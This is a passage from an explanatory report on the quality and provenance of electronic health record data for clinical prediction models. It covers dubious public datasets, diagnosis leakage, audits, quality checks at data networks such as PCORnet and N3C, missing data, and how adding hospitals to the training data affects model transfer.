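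Some authors supplied an origin themselves, and gave conflicting accounts. Different papers attributed the same stroke dataset to clinics in Bangladesh, to the World Health Organization, to volunteers and to records from the consultancy McKinsey. When critics challenged another paper, its corresponding author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that an authors' note on a July 2026 preprint defended the stroke dataset as "widely adopted", using a figure taken from the work that had exposed it.

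Kaggle says that uploaders are responsible for describing their data, that synthetic data are legitimate for testing software, and that the two datasets do not break its rules. The first two points are reasonable. A student can learn logistic regression from invented patients without harming anyone, but it becomes a problem when a journal accepts the result as medical evidence. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles, but the stroke dataset was still online.

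Kaggle did remove a related collection of photographs that supposedly showed people having strokes. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause, and others showed Sylvester Stallone. Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, had told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle acted only after a dental journal complained that someone had copied its pictures.

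The problem is wider than stroke and diabetes. Dominy (2026) reports in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* that more than 90 papers used a collection of children's photographs that its developer had taken from websites about autism without verifying any diagnosis. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (November 2026) describes more than a dozen papers that seem to rely on fingerprint images with no information about anyone's blood type.

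None of these datasets came from a hospital data trust, where contracts at least identify each contributing hospital. But a hospital that buys a finished model may be unable to tell which kind of data it was trained on unless the seller discloses its sources.

### Diagnoses that arrive too early

Even a real record from a known hospital can be misleading if its date is wrong. Suppose a woman enters hospital on Monday with pneumonia, and her kidneys fail on Thursday. After she goes home, a clerk adds a billing code for kidney failure. The hospital stores the code for the whole admission, without a time, so the engineer who converts the records gives it Monday's date. A model meant to predict on Monday evening whether her kidneys will fail now has the answer in its input data, a problem researchers call leakage.

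*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. It used logistic regressions to predict which of 131,007 patients who had stayed at least three days would die in hospital or by the day after discharge. About 3.2% died in that period. One model used only facts available at the time of prediction, while another treated every diagnosis from the admission as if doctors had known it from the start.

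| Training data | Test data | AUROC six hours after admission |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly timed | Correctly timed | 0.829 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Correctly timed | 0.642 |

A team that made this mistake with every diagnosis would report a score of 0.965. On a ward, the same model would score only 0.642, because it learned to rely on diagnosis codes that have not been recorded yet. With correct dates, it could have reached 0.829. The experiment covers one hospital, one outcome and one simple type of model. It also backdated every diagnosis, so a team that misdated only a few would probably see a smaller effect.

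Laboratory results can leak too. In one MIMIC-IV record, staff took a blood sample for a thyroid test 40 hours after admission, but the result arrived at 48 hours. A prediction at 44 hours must not use it. A lung-fluid result in another record arrived about 61 days after the sample. EHR2Trace therefore stores two times for every event and lets a model use the event only if

time it happened ≤ time of prediction, and time it became available ≤ time of prediction

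Ignoring the second condition made little difference in this experiment, changing the AUROC by no more than 0.012. Backdated diagnoses were the serious problem.

The software also links every event to the row it came from, and distinguishes between a doctor ordering a drug, the pharmacy supplying it and a nurse giving it to the patient. It converted 846.4 million events from three datasets. To test its checks, Yang and colleagues planted 28 kinds of error, and the software found them all. Without the checks that compare one stage of the conversion with another, it found only 13. The team that wrote the checks also chose the errors, so a hospital's own mistakes may be harder to catch.

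Software cannot recover a time that a hospital never recorded. In MIMIC-IV, 11.3% of timed events had no separate record of when the information became available, and in a University of Colorado dataset 99.8% had none. For these events, EHR2Trace assumes that staff knew the fact as soon as it happened, and flags the assumption. The kidney team should ask each hospital whether the date beside a diagnosis is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, the day of admission or the day a clerk entered the code.

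### What each remedy can prove

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned releases with permanent identifiers | Which version of the data a study used | Whether the records are real |
| Dataset documentation | What the data's owners say about their origin and gaps | Whether that account is true |
| Automatic logs | What programs did to each record | Whether each step was medically sensible |
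| Audit at the source hospitals | Whether a sample of rows matches patients' files | Whether every other row does |
| Article 10 of the EU AI Act | Whether a manufacturer has met its legal duties on data | How sound the data behind research papers are |

The International Stroke Trial is a good example of a public dataset with a clear origin. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used its records of 19,435 patients in 36 countries, and gives the dataset's version number, permanent identifier and licence. Anyone can find the same file and read how the trial enrolled its patients. OneFlorida also registers an identifier for each quarterly release, though it leads to a description rather than the data. But anyone can give an identifier to an invented dataset, and an identifier is of limited use if the release it refers to disappears, as many N3C releases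 have.

STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham in England, has published recommendations on documenting health datasets. It asks dataset creators to explain where the data came from, why they were collected, who is in them and who is missing. Data holders will also have to provide descriptions for European dataset catalogues. A form like this makes missing answers visible, which would have exposed the Kaggle datasets early, but it is less effective when people guess the answers.

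Automatic logging replaces some of that trust with evidence. Speakers at a session described in the conference programme *Trustworthy data for trustworthy AI* (Vitalis, 2026) proposed recording every change to the data as the software makes it, then checking the record against formal rules. The kidney team could write a rule that no training row may belong to a patient who withdrew before the release date. The speakers had used the method on large sets of insurance claims, but the programme gives no results.

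An audit is the only remedy here that compares the data with the patients' own files, and a small one can be surprisingly informative. Suppose 5% of the coastal hospital's rows were false. The chance that a random sample of 60 rows would contain none of them is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

so the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking whether hospitals exist takes even less work. If half of Surgisphere's 671 hospitals had never supplied data, an auditor who telephoned ten of them at random would have had about one chance in a thousand of missing the problem.

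Felix Ritchie, who developed the Five Safes, wants a public register of independently validated datasets, and told Dominy that journals should refuse papers that use any others. Dominy outlines a system that would protect the registered data with a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The blockchain would show that nobody had changed a dataset since its registration, but independent validation would still have to establish that the data were true when registered. Strictly refusing papers that use unregistered data could also shut out small hospitals that cannot afford certification.

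Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these practices compulsory for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Manufacturers must have procedures covering where the training data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, and how the data were labelled and cleaned. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The 2024 text set a start date of 2 August 2027 for these devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so it would not have stopped Surgisphere's papers or most of the stroke models.

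### Tracing a record without exposing the patient

A complete provenance record can be traced to an individual patient. If an auditor can use a list of names and codes to match patient code 4471 to a file at the coastal hospital, anyone who steals the list can do the same. Removing the link between names and codes protects the patient, but then nobody can check whether the record describes a real person.

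Honest brokers offer a way around this. The auditor could send the coastal hospital 60 random codes, and its broker could open the files and report how many creatinine results match. No names would leave the hospital. But the hospital would be checking itself, so a stricter audit would put an outsider, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, alongside the broker.

Dates create a similar conflict, because exact dates help identify patients but also reveal leakage. A hospital can shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. An auditor can still see that her kidney-failure code was recorded nine days after admission, without learning when she was in hospital. If the hospital keeps only the year of each date, the auditor can't check this.

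Privacy can also limit scrutiny of a paper after it is retracted. When *Scientific Reports* retracted a study that had used the stroke photographs, it made the article's content inaccessible to protect the people pictured. That was probably right, since several of the pictures appear to show a child whose parents had agreed only to a medical publication. But other researchers can no longer examine the study.

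### Why federated data are harder to audit

An auditor can test the whole conversion of records in a centralised pool by drawing a random sample from one database. In a federated network, the coordinator has no rows to sample, so the auditor has to visit every hospital, get permission from each and learn how each one converted its records.

Hospital records also keep changing as staff add late results and correct old codes. If the kidney team repeats its training next year, the three hospitals will send different numbers even if nobody made a mistake. Kohane and colleagues recommend that each hospital archive the data used for a study along with the code that extracted them. A federated network needs such an archive at every site for every training run.

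The hospitals can make these archives harder to tamper with unnoticed by using a hash function, which calculates a short code from a file's contents. Before training, each hospital would send the coordinator the code for its saved file. An auditor could later recalculate the code, and a match would show that nobody had altered the file. It would not prove that the hospital had trained on that file, so the training software should calculate the code itself when it reads the data.

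Local staff can still check suspicious values against the original records, as they did in atomCAT. The kidney team should agree on these checks and archives before the first round of training, because a hospital that has overwritten its data cannot recreate it for an auditor.

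## How do records differ between hospitals, and who is missing from them?

In the kidney network, records show kidney failure within two years for 3% of patients at the city and coastal hospitals, but only 2% at the rural hospital. Rural patients may be healthier, or the nearest dialysis unit may be in the city, so that some of their kidney failure appears only in another hospital's records. The gap could also be due to chance, since the rural hospital recorded only six cases.

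### Real differences and recording differences

Hospitals differ in which patients they treat, how they treat them, and how they record that care. The same pattern in the data can come from differences in patients and treatment or from differences in recording.

| What the team sees at one hospital | Possible real difference | Possible recording difference |
|---|---|---|
| Higher blood pressure | Patients are older | The monitors read slightly high |
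| More depression | More patients are depressed | Doctors get paid to screen for it |
| Few creatinine results | Few patients are at risk | Doctors order the test only when they are worried |
| No metformin prescriptions | Doctors prefer other drugs | The pharmacy system does not send data to the research database |

*Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) cites research in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new diagnoses, and a study in which at least 100 clinics reported patients' falls inconsistently.

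Hospitals that buy the same software may still store the same fact differently. Epic, for example, lets each hospital design its own forms for recording observations, as Bian, Lyu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the practice of data quality evaluation in a national clinical data*.

A model can use real differences between patients, such as age, at any hospital, but differences in how staff record data help it only where staff keep recording the same way.

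### Conformance, completeness and plausibility

Most networks check their data using the three categories in *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* (Kahn et al., 2016).

**Conformance** means that values follow the required format and structure. If the sex column allows only "Male", "Female" and "Unknown", an entry of "2" fails. So does a laboratory result whose patient code is not in the patient table.

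**Completeness** means that values are present, whether or not they are right. A hospital visit with no visit number is incomplete.

**Plausibility** means that values are believable, alone or in combination. *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* gives the example that a patient's date of birth must come before the date of treatment. Duplicate records and impossible trends are also plausibility problems.

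A team can check each category against the database itself and common knowledge, which Kahn and colleagues call verification, or against an outside source, which they call validation. Verification would catch a patient aged 214. Validation might compare the share of patients who have diabetes with the figure from a regional health survey.

A false value can satisfy all three categories. If a clerk files a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL under the wrong patient, the result has a valid code, fills its field and looks ordinary.

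### What the routine checks catch

PCORnet checks every source of data each quarter, a process it calls data characterisation. A source must pass some checks before studies can use it, while others only flag a problem for staff to investigate. By 2020 there were 38 checks, including these:

| Category | PCORnet flags a source if |
|---|---|
| Conformance | More than 5% of diagnosis, drug or test codes have the wrong length or content |
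| Completeness | Fewer than 80% of laboratory results have a LOINC code |
| Completeness | Fewer than 80% of numeric results with a LOINC code state their unit |
| Plausibility | More than 5% of records have a date in the future |
| Plausibility | The median result for a selected test is far outside the usual range |
| Loss of data | The number of patients or records in a table falls by more than 5% |

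These checks are good at finding a broken data feed or a badly translated table. But the thresholds leave room for many gaps. A hospital could pass both laboratory checks if a fifth of its results had no LOINC code and a fifth of the rest had no unit. The share of numeric results with both would then be

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

Bian and colleagues compared PCORnet's checks with the methods they found in 226 studies of data quality. Twenty-five of PCORnet's checks, including a few it had since dropped, tested whether something was present. They counted none that compared related facts within a record, although a check for illogical dates comes close. They also found none that compared the data with another source or with a gold standard, such as a doctor's reading of the full patient file, and none that tested comparability, meaning whether the same item is equally available and reliable at different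 sites.

Most of the reviewers worked at the University of Florida, whose data PCORnet checks, so they knew the process well. They explain that the gaps exist because the routine checks are meant to catch common, easy errors, and each study then has to run its own checks. *Sharing EHR data of patients with rare diseases for research* describes a German rare-disease network that does this with seven measures, four of them about rare-disease cases and their codes.

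Hospitals can run OHDSI's free Data Quality Dashboard on their own OMOP databases. It generates a large set of database queries from templates and reports the share of checks that pass. At Shriners Children's, the pass rate for conformance rose from 80.7% to 88.1% after the hospital system moved to a newer version of OMOP.

Marteau and colleagues also added their own checks, including one that compared how complete the columns were at each hospital in the system. They found slight differences and concluded that values were not missing purely at random. A single pass rate for the whole database would not have shown which hospital had the gaps.

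### What N3C found after local checks

Hospitals that sent data to N3C had already run their own network's data quality checks. Pfaff, Girvin and colleagues (2021), in *Synergies between Centralized and Federated Approaches to Data Quality*, reviewed the 56 sites whose data N3C had released. At 37 of them (66%), the central team had found at least one problem that the site had to fix. The count leaves out sites still correcting their data, so the share among all contributors may have been higher.

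Eleven sites sent Covid test results that were unusable as submitted. Some were free text, and one site had mapped a result, presumably "negative", to a code meaning only "Not".

Sites also recorded deaths differently. Some listed patients who had died but gave no dates. Another put every patient in its death table and left the date blank for those still alive. Each method made sense locally, but a program that treated every row as a death would have counted all patients as dead at the site that listed everyone, and one that required a date would have missed the deaths recorded without dates.

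Seven sites had an implausible mix of visit types, such as far too many or too few hospital stays. After feedback, all five sites with an unusual share of hospital stays moved closer to the average, though some moved away again when they sent new data. Moving closer to the average is weak evidence of accuracy, because a specialist hospital may really have an unusual share of inpatients. The central team had to ask the site before treating the difference as a mistake.

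Pfaff and colleagues argue that many of these problems would have been hard to find without pooling the data. A federated network can compare sites' totals, as PCORnet and TriNetX do, but not the individual records behind them. Their argument is reasonable, but they helped run N3C and did not test a federated network with similar resources. N3C also gave every site an expert in its data model, and some of the improvement probably came from that help.

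#### Inferring a missing unit

Many laboratory results arrived at N3C without a unit. In *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements in a very large*, Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022) examined 52 kinds of measurement from 55 contributors and report that 41% of contributors' records lacked units. Where units were present, they chose one standard unit for each measurement, had clinicians review the conversion formulas and removed results outside an accepted range. This harmonised 88.1% of the values.

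Where a contributor gave no units at all for a test, the team compared its results with everyone else's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value x, let F₁(x) be the share of the contributor's results at or below x, and F₂(x) the same share in the comparison group. The test looks for the largest gap between the two:

D = maximum of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Suppose a hospital's unlabelled creatinine results are mostly between 60 and 110. Almost all results in mg/dL are below 10, so D is close to 1 when the team compares the hospital's results with those. D might be 0.05 for the comparison with results in µmol/L, so the missing unit is almost certainly µmol/L. The team inferred units for 78.2% of the records that lacked them.

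The method works well for creatinine because the two units differ by a factor of 88. It is riskier when the factor is small. An average weight of 30 kg is 66 pounds, so a children's hospital that recorded pounds could look like an adult hospital that recorded kilograms. The software would then misclassify a real difference between patients as a difference in units, or the reverse.

Unit errors are common in ordinary data too. Some OneFlorida partners sent heights in centimetres where PCORnet expects inches, so a person 170 cm tall would be recorded as more than 14 feet tall. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* lists eight units for creatinine across the data sources of a chronic kidney disease project. One was "mmol", which is a unit of amount, not concentration.

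### When two records of one person disagree

Linking a patient's records exposes errors that checks on one hospital's data can't find. *The OneFlorida Data Trust* reports on 2.2 million linked pairs of records in OneFlorida. Excluding unknown values, the patient's recorded sex differed in 0.17% of pairs, race in 2.6%, and Hispanic ethnicity in 3.7%.

At those rates, the 2.2 million pairs would include about 3,700 conflicts over sex and 81,000 over ethnicity. Some differences in race are not errors, because a person can belong to more than one race. There could also be more wrong links than the low figure for sex suggests. The software links people by details such as their names, and two people with the same first name are usually the same sex, so a wrong link would often produce no conflict over sex.

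OneFlorida normally uses the details from the patient's most recent visit. If these are recorded as "unknown" or "other", it looks for a known value in an older record. This fills gaps, but the latest entry isn't necessarily correct.

Part of the problem is how staff ask about race and ethnicity. Insurance claims often combine the two in one question, so someone recorded as "Black" has no known ethnicity and someone recorded as "Hispanic" has no known race. *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity* (2022) reports that data problems in N3C affected some racial and ethnic groups more than others. A team checking whether its model works equally well for Black and white patients may therefore have the least reliable labels for the patients it is most worried about.

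Diagnoses can conflict as well. Morris, Donahoo and colleagues (2020), in *An Iterative Process for Identifying Pediatric Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, found children with codes for both type 1 and type 2 diabetes, often because they had seen several doctors. Every one of those codes could have passed a conformance check. The team classed each child as whichever type appeared more often. When specialists read the files, they confirmed 124 of the 131 children classed as type 1 but only 33 of the 64 classed as type 2.

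### When a missing test is informative

Doctors usually order a test for a reason, so whether a result is missing from a patient's record is related to the patient's health. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they checked whether having the test, regardless of its result, was associated with being alive three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. They found an association for 233 tests (86%). Patients who had the test were more likely to die within three years for 211 of these tests and less likely for the other 22, which included tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

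In 118 of the 174 tests for which researchers compared the two (68%), the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Few healthy people have blood taken at 4 a.m., and 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at that hour survived. Among patients tested at 4 p.m., survival was 93.0% with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with a high one.

The models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time. A doctor who combined many results would learn much more. The data also come from 2005 and 2006, and other hospitals have different routines. Those differences make the pattern hard to use in pooled data. Agniel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that patients with kidney failure are more likely than healthier patients to have creatinine measured between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The kidney model could learn to treat a night-time test as a warning,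 and then raise its risk estimate for every patient at a hospital that draws routine blood samples at 5 a.m.

#### The same test at two hospitals

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it in patients who may have a severe infection. Suppose hospitals A and B each treat 1,000 patients, and 100 die at each hospital. Hospital A measures lactate in everyone. Hospital B measures it only in the 200 patients its doctors are most worried about, and 80 of them die.

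| | Lactate measured | Deaths | Mortality | Not measured | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Hospital B | 200 | 80 | 40% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Pool | 1,200 | 180 | 15% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

A model whose only input is whether someone measured lactate will learn the pooled figures. It will assign a 15% risk to every patient at A, where the true average is 10%, and to the 200 worrying patients at B, 40% of whom die.

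The error won't show up in the pooled test results. The model predicts 150 deaths at A (15% of 1,000) and 50 at B (15% of 200 plus 2.5% of 800), for a total of 200. Since 100 patients died at each hospital, the model looks perfectly calibrated overall, although it predicts 50% too many deaths at A and only half the deaths at B.

If the team also tells the model which hospital each patient is in, it can learn the correct figures of 10%, 40% and 2.5%. That does not help at a third hospital, which has its own testing practices. If the team removes the information about who had the test, the model gives everyone 10%, which is right on average at both hospitals but loses the information that B's doctors used to decide whom to test.

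Teams often fill in missing results with a typical or predicted value. At B, a normal lactate would be a sensible guess for most of the 800 untested patients, because they seemed well, but it would be a bad guess at a hospital where doctors measured lactate and the results never reached the database. The missing values look the same in the data either way, so the team has to ask the hospital why they are missing.

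Filling in missing values may not remove the pattern of who was tested either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a separate model that fills in missing values for 39 blood measurements, and states that some information about who had which test still reaches the prediction model.

### Who is absent

People who do not see a doctor have no record to pool. N3C's comparison group of people with no recorded Covid infection includes only those with at least one visit since January 2020, according to *Understanding Comorbidities in Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*. He, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Multiple Chronic Conditions Among Older Adults in Florida and the United States*, note that many uninsured Americans appear in such data only at 65, when they qualify for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.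 Undocumented immigrants do not qualify for Medicare when they turn 65.

Other patients get care, but from clinics that lack the resources to join. A small clinic may have nobody who can extract and translate its records. OneFlorida tries to include safety-net clinics, which serve poorer and uninsured patients, and has added a community health centre in Tallahassee. It also works with an organisation that helps small practices use health software. Even so, its partners in Florida serve an estimated 40–50% of the state's population.

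A third group is patients who use several health systems, each of which holds only part of their records. A woman may have her blood tests at one system and her emergency care at another that does not share data. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) warn in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* that a single site's records can therefore lack critical events. Pooling helps only if both systems belong to the pool and the software links her records.

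Hospital records also miss many deaths that happen elsewhere. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, and 100 of each hospital's patients die within a year. If one hospital sends dying patients home and records 60 of the deaths, while the other cares for them on its wards and records 95, the first will seem much safer. In the kidney study, a man who died at home before starting dialysis might be counted as having gone two years without kidney failure.

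Death registries can fill much of this gap. OneFlorida bought a commercial set of death records in 2020 and updates it monthly. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses*, a study of patients with advanced lung cancer, found only modest bias when a database contained more than 90% of deaths, but warned of larger errors below that. Several authors worked for Flatiron Health, which supplied the data and so had an interest in showing that 90% was enough.

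### How typical are OneFlorida's patients?

He and colleagues compared 40,087 hospital patients aged 65 or over in OneFlorida with 2.4 million records from the National Inpatient Sample, which covers about a fifth of stays in US community hospitals. Both datasets were from 2013.

| | OneFlorida | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 14.6% | 9.5% |
| High blood pressure | 81.0% | 76.3% |
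| High cholesterol or other blood fats | 52.4% | 45.9% |
| Diabetes | 35.3% | 33.9% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 31.2% | 33.2% |
| Heart failure | 19.8% | 25.4% |

The same ten conditions were the most common in both the national sample and OneFlorida. According to the paper's summary, they also ranked in the same order, but in the paper's own figures heart failure is eighth in the national sample and tenth in OneFlorida. The researchers conclude that the two populations are similar enough for OneFlorida to be a useful resource. That is fair for a broad survey of common diseases, but a team studying heart failure would have reason to worry about a gap of more than five percentage points.

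The gap may not be a real difference in health. The national sample cannot link repeat visits by the same person, so it may count people with heart failure, who often return, several times. OneFlorida may also have counted some people more than once if they had records at several of its partners. It had no hospitals in Tampa at the time, though it has since added some.

Comparing groups of hospital patients can't show who never reaches a hospital, so researchers also need a survey of the general population. In one such survey, 43% of older men and 54% of older women reported arthritis, about twice the share in the hospital data, probably because doctors mostly treat arthritis outside hospital. He and colleagues also describe a New York system whose estimates for diabetes, high blood pressure, smoking and obesity were close to a local survey's, but whose estimates for depression and flu vaccination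 were much too low.

More recent evidence does not suggest that larger networks have solved this. *Data quality considerations for evaluating COVID-19 treatments using real world data*, which draws lessons from N3C, still describes wide variation between US health systems in the availability and quality of their data. Adding hospitals makes the sample larger, but it still includes only people who use hospitals that can take part.

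### Repairing data or leaving a site out

A team can repair a record when the missing information still exists somewhere. It can infer a unit from the pattern of results, find a death in a registry or use the original label to correct a wrong code, but it can't recover a lactate result if nobody measured lactate.

A common alternative is to keep only patients with plenty of data, but these tend to be the sickest. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics in New York. Patients with severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthiest class of patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. If the kidney team kept only people with at least five creatinine tests, it would lose many of the healthier patients and overestimate the average risk.

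Stricter selection can still be worthwhile. In a study of pneumonia, *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak and colleagues, 2011) found that errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured death rate. Narrowing the group brought the result closer to that of a carefully checked dataset, but the paper warned that a much narrower group might have its own biases, which would be hard to estimate.

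Leaving out a whole site involves the same trade-off. When Morris and colleagues applied their diabetes definition across OneFlorida, it found too many children with type 2 diabetes, so they then required a prescription for metformin, a common diabetes drug. They excluded the five OneFlorida sites that had sent no prescribing data, because the new rule would have found no type 2 diabetes there.

Excluding the five sites was better than treating missing prescriptions as proof that nobody took the drug. But the team acknowledges that the results may not apply to the whole state, and it does not describe how the excluded sites' patients differed from the rest. Any of the five sites that sent laboratory data could still have contributed type 1 diabetes cases, because the team's definition accepted a high blood-sugar result in place of an insulin prescription.

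The kidney team would face this choice if the rural hospital could not send blood-pressure readings. Without that hospital, the study would lose all of the hospital's patients, but the problem would not be visible in the totals because the overall rate of kidney failure would barely change, from 171 in 5,800 (2.9%) to 165 in 5,500 (3.0%). The team could instead fit one model with blood pressure and a simpler one without it, and use the simpler one to keep the rural patients in.

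## Does training on more hospitals make a model work better in a new one?

A model trained on records from several hospitals usually works better in a new hospital than a model trained on records from one hospital picked at random. But it may work no better than a model trained at the one hospital that most resembles the new one, and adding another hospital's records sometimes makes a model worse. A hospital with several thousand patients of its own may do as well by training a model only on their records.

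### Why more hospitals should help

More hospitals supply more cases. The rural hospital has six cases of kidney failure to learn from, while the three hospitals together have 171.

Records from more hospitals are also more varied. Suppose a hospital orders the same set of tests whenever its doctors suspect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A model trained there can learn to predict sepsis from those test orders, but this fails at a hospital with a different routine. A model trained on records from both hospitals is more likely to rely on signs that predict sepsis at both, such as falling blood pressure.

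A single source can also lack whole groups of patients. Reps, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases*, used one insurance database that covers only people aged 65 or younger. A model trained on it cannot learn how risk changes in older people.

Early results were encouraging. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) used eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals. A model trained on many hospitals worked well at others, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data. In atomCAT, models trained at fourteen cancer centres also ranked patients at two new centres better than models trained at one centre did.

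### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Hospitals differ in how common an outcome is, and a model can use that difference to predict the outcome without learning anything about patients.

| | Patients | With the outcome | Without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Pool | 2,000 | 350 | 1,650 |

A model that knows only the hospital gives everyone at A a risk of 30% and everyone at B a risk of 5%. The pool contains 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The model ranks a pair correctly if the patient with the outcome is at A and the other is at B, which happens in 300 × 950 = 285,000 pairs. It gets the reverse case wrong, in 50 × 700 = 35,000 pairs. In the other 257,500 pairs, both patients are at the same hospital and have the same predicted risk. The AUROC counts each of these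 ties as half a success:

AUROC = (285,000 + ½ × 257,500) / 577,500 ≈ 0.72

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The model still looks well calibrated, because its predicted totals of 300 cases at A and 50 at B match the actual ones. But a doctor at either hospital couldn't use it to identify which patients are at higher risk, and it would have no sensible prediction for hospital C.

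A model can often identify the hospital from other details in the data, even when its name is left out. In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed that a neural network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. In 2021, Howard and colleagues found that models could also identify which institution had supplied a microscope slide of a tumour. Hospital records contain similar clues, such as a local code or a test that only one hospital orders routinely.

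#### How often it does harm

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured the damage that adding a second hospital's data can do, using about 650,000 chest X-rays in four public collections, each from a different hospital. For each of nine diagnostic labels, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on new patients from the two hospitals, grouped by hospital and by whether they had the disease. They scored each network by its lowest accuracy across the four groups.

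Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 43% of the comparisons (47 of 108), even though half of the test concerned that hospital. The share rose to 51% when the total number of training images was kept the same.

The errors suggest that the networks had learned to use a patient's hospital to predict the diagnosis. If pneumonia is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a network that does this will be more accurate on sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, but less accurate on healthy patients at A and sick patients at B. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 harmful cases.

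The effect of adding a second hospital also depended on the disease. It almost always helped the networks detect an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but it often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to rely on clues about the hospital when the disease itself is hard to see. They also tried discarding images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals, which helped often but not always.

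Accuracy depends on the cut-off above which the network reports a disease, so a hospital might recover some of the lost accuracy by changing the cut-off. The experiment also used only images, and it tested the network at hospitals that had contributed training data. It shows that adding a hospital can reduce accuracy at the participating hospitals, but it does not measure the effect at a new one.

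### Which hospital to add

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, ran a comparable experiment with hospital records. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using 1,500 intensive-care stays from each of 12 of the larger hospitals in eICU. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443's patients to the training data raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

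The team looked for a way to tell in advance which hospitals would help. Comparing the hospitals' death rates or mix of ages, sexes and races did not reliably predict how well a model would transfer. A second model, which predicted which of two hospitals a record came from, was a better guide. If the average predicted probability that the added hospital's records came from that hospital is near 0.5, the two hospitals look alike, while an average near 1 means their records are easy to tell apart.

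Models tended to transfer worse between hospitals with a higher score, but the correlation was only −0.30. The score therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation (0.30²) and is a rough guide at best.

For hospital 199, the team used the score to choose three hospitals to add:

| Training data | AUROC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
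| Plus a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

These differences are small. Each test set had 400 patients, and at typical death rates of 5–10%, only 20 to 40 of them would have died. The team repeated the training 25 times with different data splits, which reduces the effect of chance but does not increase the number of deaths in the data. Adding the three most similar hospitals improved the overall score at hospital 199 but cut accuracy in its worst-served group of patients from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues think the small size of the groups explains this drop.

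A model may do worse at a new hospital, even one with similar patients, if that hospital treats or records them differently. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that models generally did worse at other sites than at the one where they were trained. Giving more weight to training patients who resembled those at the new site hardly helped, so the difference in patients' recorded characteristics was probably not the main obstacle.

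### Three health systems and twelve predictions

In August 2026, Burkhart and colleagues compared local, transferred, centralised and federated training on the same patients. Few studies can make this comparison, because hospitals that choose federated learning usually cannot pool their records centrally.

The data came from 122,251 patients: 22,000 at the University of Chicago, 65,756 at Northwestern Medicine and 34,495 at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the source of MIMIC-IV. The team used each patient's first hospital stay of more than 24 hours that included a move to intensive care within the first 24. All three systems had translated their records into CLIF, but their patients differed. For example, 55% of patients at the University of Chicago were African American, compared with 12% at Northwestern and 7% at Beth Israel Deaconess.

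The main model was a generative event model, which learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, as Foresight does. Once trained, it turns the data from a patient's first 24 hours into a list of numbers, which a logistic regression uses to predict what will happen later.

The twelve outcomes included death and the need for a ventilator, continuous dialysis or drugs that raise blood pressure. The others were severe anaemia, a very fast heartbeat, and dangerously high or low blood pressure, potassium or sodium. The team left out patients who had the outcome in the first 24 hours.

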